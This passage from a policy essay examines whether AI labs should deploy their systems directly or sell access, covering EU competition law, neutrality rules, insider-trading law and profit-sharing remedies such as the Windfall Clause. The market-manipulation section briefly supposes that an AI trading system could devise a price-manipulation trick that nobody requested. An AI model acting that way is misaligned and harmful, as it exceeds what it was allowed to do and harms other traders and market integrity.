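In the European Union, a company can count as dominant with 40% to 50% of a market, and a dominant company has a special duty not to distort competition. But in the 1998 *Bronner* case, the European Court of Justice set a strict test for when refusing to supply a rival is unlawful. Under that test, a refusal is unlawful only if the rival cannot do without the input, the refusal threatens to eliminate all competition from that rival, and the owner has no good reason for it.

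In 2025 the same court limited that test. Google had kept an app for finding charging points off Android Auto, its system for car screens. The court ruled that the *Bronner* test doesn't apply to a platform that its owner built for other companies to use as well. As in the United States, a lab is therefore in a safer position if it never sells access. A dominant lab with an open API might have to justify shutting out a competitor, while a lab that built its system purely for its own use could still rely on the stricter *Bronner* test.

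The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further by banning the largest online platforms from favouring their own products. But the European Commission decided not to extend it to generative AI services, according to Ramzanali and Wheeler's Brookings article *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026).

### Rules for equal treatment

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule for AI, modelled on the rules that stopped railways and telephone companies from favouring some customers over others. English courts imposed a similar duty on innkeepers as early as the fourteenth century. A lab would have to offer similar customers similar access, speed, price and quality, and could not favour its own apps. This would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. A lab could still charge more for faster service and refuse criminals or hostile governments.

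Ramzanali and Wheeler would also forbid labs from using customers' data to copy those customers' products. Brookings supported a neutrality rule in its earlier article on labs that compete with their customers, but thought Congress unlikely to pass one soon. Ramzanali and Rajan see other routes, including a Federal Trade Commission regulation or a court order in an antitrust case. They expect a regulation to face lawsuits, though, and doubt that labs would follow voluntary principles for long.

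The rule would apply only to labs that offer an API to outsiders, since a lab that sold no access would have no customers to treat equally. The rule might even encourage a lab to close its API. Besanson's lab would prefer to sell its rivals a slightly worse service, but if it had to give them equal service, it might stop selling to them.

### Is it legal to trade on better analysis?

A lab may generally trade on conclusions that its system draws from public information, even if nobody else could have drawn them. American insider-trading law punishes people who breach a duty by trading on secret information, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that knowing more than the other side is not a crime in itself. Under the EU's market-abuse rules, research based on public data doesn't normally count as inside information.

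A lab that trades for its own profit and also sells access to its AI would have to keep the trading business strictly separate from customers' requests and from any model trained on them. For example, a law firm might paste the draft of a secret merger agreement into a chatbot. If the lab's trading system saw the draft and bought shares in the target company, the lab would be illegally misusing information that a customer had entrusted to it.

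Trading on the lab's own plans is less clear-cut. Shares in Thomson Reuters fell sharply when Anthropic released its legal tools, and Anthropic could have made money by betting against them the day before. American law probably allows this because the plans were Anthropic's own, much as a company may buy some of a target's shares before announcing a takeover. An employee who secretly did the same for personal profit would probably be breaking the law.

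Market manipulation, such as placing fake orders to move a price, is also illegal. But prosecutors often have to prove intent, which would be difficult if a system had worked out the trick without anyone at the lab asking for it.

### Reasons to keep the system in the lab's hands

The best argument for direct use is that fewer people could misuse the system. If one user in 100,000 wanted to build a weapon, a service with 100 million users would have a thousand such people trying to get past its safeguards. A lab that sold only finished drugs or software could limit access to a few hundred screened employees. Besanson accepts that restricting a dangerous model can make society better off even when it gives the lab a commercial advantage.

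This argument supports withholding dangerous abilities, which a lab can do while still selling the rest. Anthropic, for example, sells Fable to anyone and limits Mythos to approved users. A lab would have a case for complete secrecy only if it couldn't separate the useful abilities from the dangerous ones, or if its safeguards kept failing.

Vipra and Korinek find that concentration could help or harm safety. A few labs are easier to monitor than many, and a lab with no close rival can spend more time on testing. But a monopolist's profits pay for more chips and better researchers, which could help it build dangerous systems sooner.

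Profits from direct use could also fund work that markets neglect. Anthropic's research on neglected diseases is a small example, and a lab with hundreds of billions of dollars in profit could do much more. But the lab could spend licensing income the same way, so this argument favours direct use only if direct use earns more and the lab gives the money away.

Some ways of profiting from the system are also easier to justify than others. A new drug helps patients even at a high price. Trading may be the quickest way for a lab to make money with its system, but it is among the least useful to anyone else. A lab that spots a mispriced share an hour before everyone else makes most of its profit at other traders' expense, and the public gains little from having the right price an hour sooner.

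### Reasons to let others use it

Under direct use, one company's managers would decide which industries to enter and which firms to ruin. They would also have a lot of money for lobbying, and Vipra and Korinek expect a concentrated AI industry to gain more influence over its regulators. Even well-intentioned managers could make large mistakes if nobody else had a system good enough to challenge their judgement.

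Outsiders would also find it harder to learn how the system behaves. Anyone with API access can test a model for bias or dangerous behaviour and publish the results, but people who buy a drug or an insurance policy from a lab can't test the system that designed it. This is partly why Patel proposes that labs release a model before using it for AI research. Government inspectors could do some of the testing, but a few inspectors would probably miss faults that millions of users would find.

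If only the lab could use its system, customers would lose the means to compete. An accountant who can rent the system for a few hundred dollars a month could start a firm that challenges a large one. Without access, the accountant has to compete against the system or look for other work.

Altman has taken this side of the argument. In July 2026 he said that he wanted to put the technology "in everyone's hands", as Big Technology reported. The next month he told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people might control AI and leave everyone else with no say, according to the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026). In a public statement, OpenAI also rejects a future in which a few institutions control most of AI's abilities and benefits.

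These statements also suit a company that earns its money by selling access. Altman promised in 2023 that OpenAI would not compete with its customers, as Vipra and Korinek reported at the time. OpenAI now sells a coding agent and business software. Altman's view may be sincere, but a statement in an interview doesn't bind OpenAI if its interests change.

On balance, a lab has good reason to use a system directly in a particular field when public access would be dangerous, the product is valuable to others, and independent inspectors can examine the system. A lab has a much weaker case for withholding a safe, general system from everyone so that it can take over its customers' businesses.

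### Sharing the profits

A lab that used its system directly could still share the profits. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) propose that AI companies make a binding promise to donate part of their profits if those profits ever become enormous compared with world output. According to *Predistribution over Redistribution*, a critical response, donations in the proposal's illustrative schedule start at 1% of any profit above 0.1% of world output.

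The earlier hypothetical lab makes $600 billion a year in a world economy that has grown to $130 trillion. The threshold is $130 billion, so the lab donates 1% of the remaining $470 billion, or $4.7 billion, which is less than 1% of its total profit. Rates would be higher on larger profits. If the rate above 1% of world output were 20%, for example, a lab that made $3 trillion would donate about $352 billion, or 12% of its profit.

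The clause covers profits from any source, so a lab couldn't escape it by trading in secret or selling drugs instead of access. But a lab that spent all its income on chips and research might report little profit and donate nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that directors can legally agree to the clause partly because a windfall is unlikely, which keeps the expected cost low. That argument weakens as a windfall becomes more likely, so labs would need to sign early. *Predistribution over Redistribution* objects that the clause takes effect only after wealth has become extremely concentrated.

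In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes spreading ownership instead. People, governments and charities around the world would buy shares in the companies that build the most capable AI. The host government would set safety rules but promise not to seize the companies. Some shares might carry extra votes, and a company could reserve those shares for citizens of countries that accept common rules on AI.

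Bostrom compares this with a project owned by the American government, which would exclude about 96% of the world's population. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone owns the same amount and 1 means one person owns everything, he puts such a project at 0.96 and worldwide share ownership at 0.90 to 0.92, both extremely unequal. Shares also cost money, and their price already includes the profits investors expect. If the hypothetical lab were worth $10 trillion and paid out all of its $600 billion profit, someone who had lost a $50,000 salary would need about $833,000 of shares to replace it.

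A lab open to outside investors could still use its system directly instead of licensing it, because in Bostrom's model the company decides what to sell and to whom. Shareholders would get money and votes, but not access to the system.

An ordinary profits tax would raise far more than the Windfall Clause at this scale. At the US federal rate of 21%, the hypothetical lab would owe $126 billion if all its profit were taxable there. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that taxes mainly benefit the citizens of the country that collects them, which might leave much of the world with little. Labs could also shift profits to countries with lower taxes.

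Governments could instead tax electricity use, which would be harder to move on paper. In *The Intelligence Dividend*, Valenti suggests a royalty of $2 per megawatt-hour on large data centres. A one-gigawatt site running all year would pay about $17.5 million. At OpenAI's past average sales per gigawatt, such a site could support about $10 billion in sales, so the royalty would have to be many times higher to share much of the gain.

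### Sharing the system

To help firms that had lost access, a government would have to require the lab to license its system, as the American government did with AT&T's patents. It would also have to control the price, because a lab with the $40 system could otherwise charge a royalty of $20 a unit. Licensed firms would stay in business, but buyers would still pay $60. If the government capped the royalty at $5, the price would fall to $45 and buyers would gain about $712, while the lab's income would drop from $800 to $275. A cap set too low would give labs less reason to build the next system, and wider access would bring back the risk of misuse.

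A government could also ban labs from owning businesses that use their systems. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator has proposed a "Glass-Steagall for AI", named after the American law of 1933 that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. A strict version would rule out direct use, even in industries where a lab's entry would lower prices. Besanson regards separation as a last resort because it eliminates the savings from running a lab and those businesses together.

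The remedies differ most in what they would do about a lab that sold no access to anyone:

| Remedy | What outsiders would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | $4.7 billion a year in the example | Voluntary, and small until profits are vast |
| Open global investment | Dividends and votes | Helps only people and institutions that can buy shares |
| Profits tax | Up to $126 billion a year in the example | Mostly benefits one country |
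| Neutrality rule | Nothing | Covers only labs with an API |
| Duty to license | Use of the system | Needs price control and makes misuse easier |
| Ban on owning other businesses | Access, if the lab still wants income from customers | Also prevents entry that would lower prices |

Taxes could start in the first profitable year, while Besanson estimates that an antitrust case takes five to ten years. If a lab's lead lasts only months, a court order to share the system would come long after other labs had built something as good. The lab might still dominate the industries it had entered, but access to an old system would do little to help anyone compete there.
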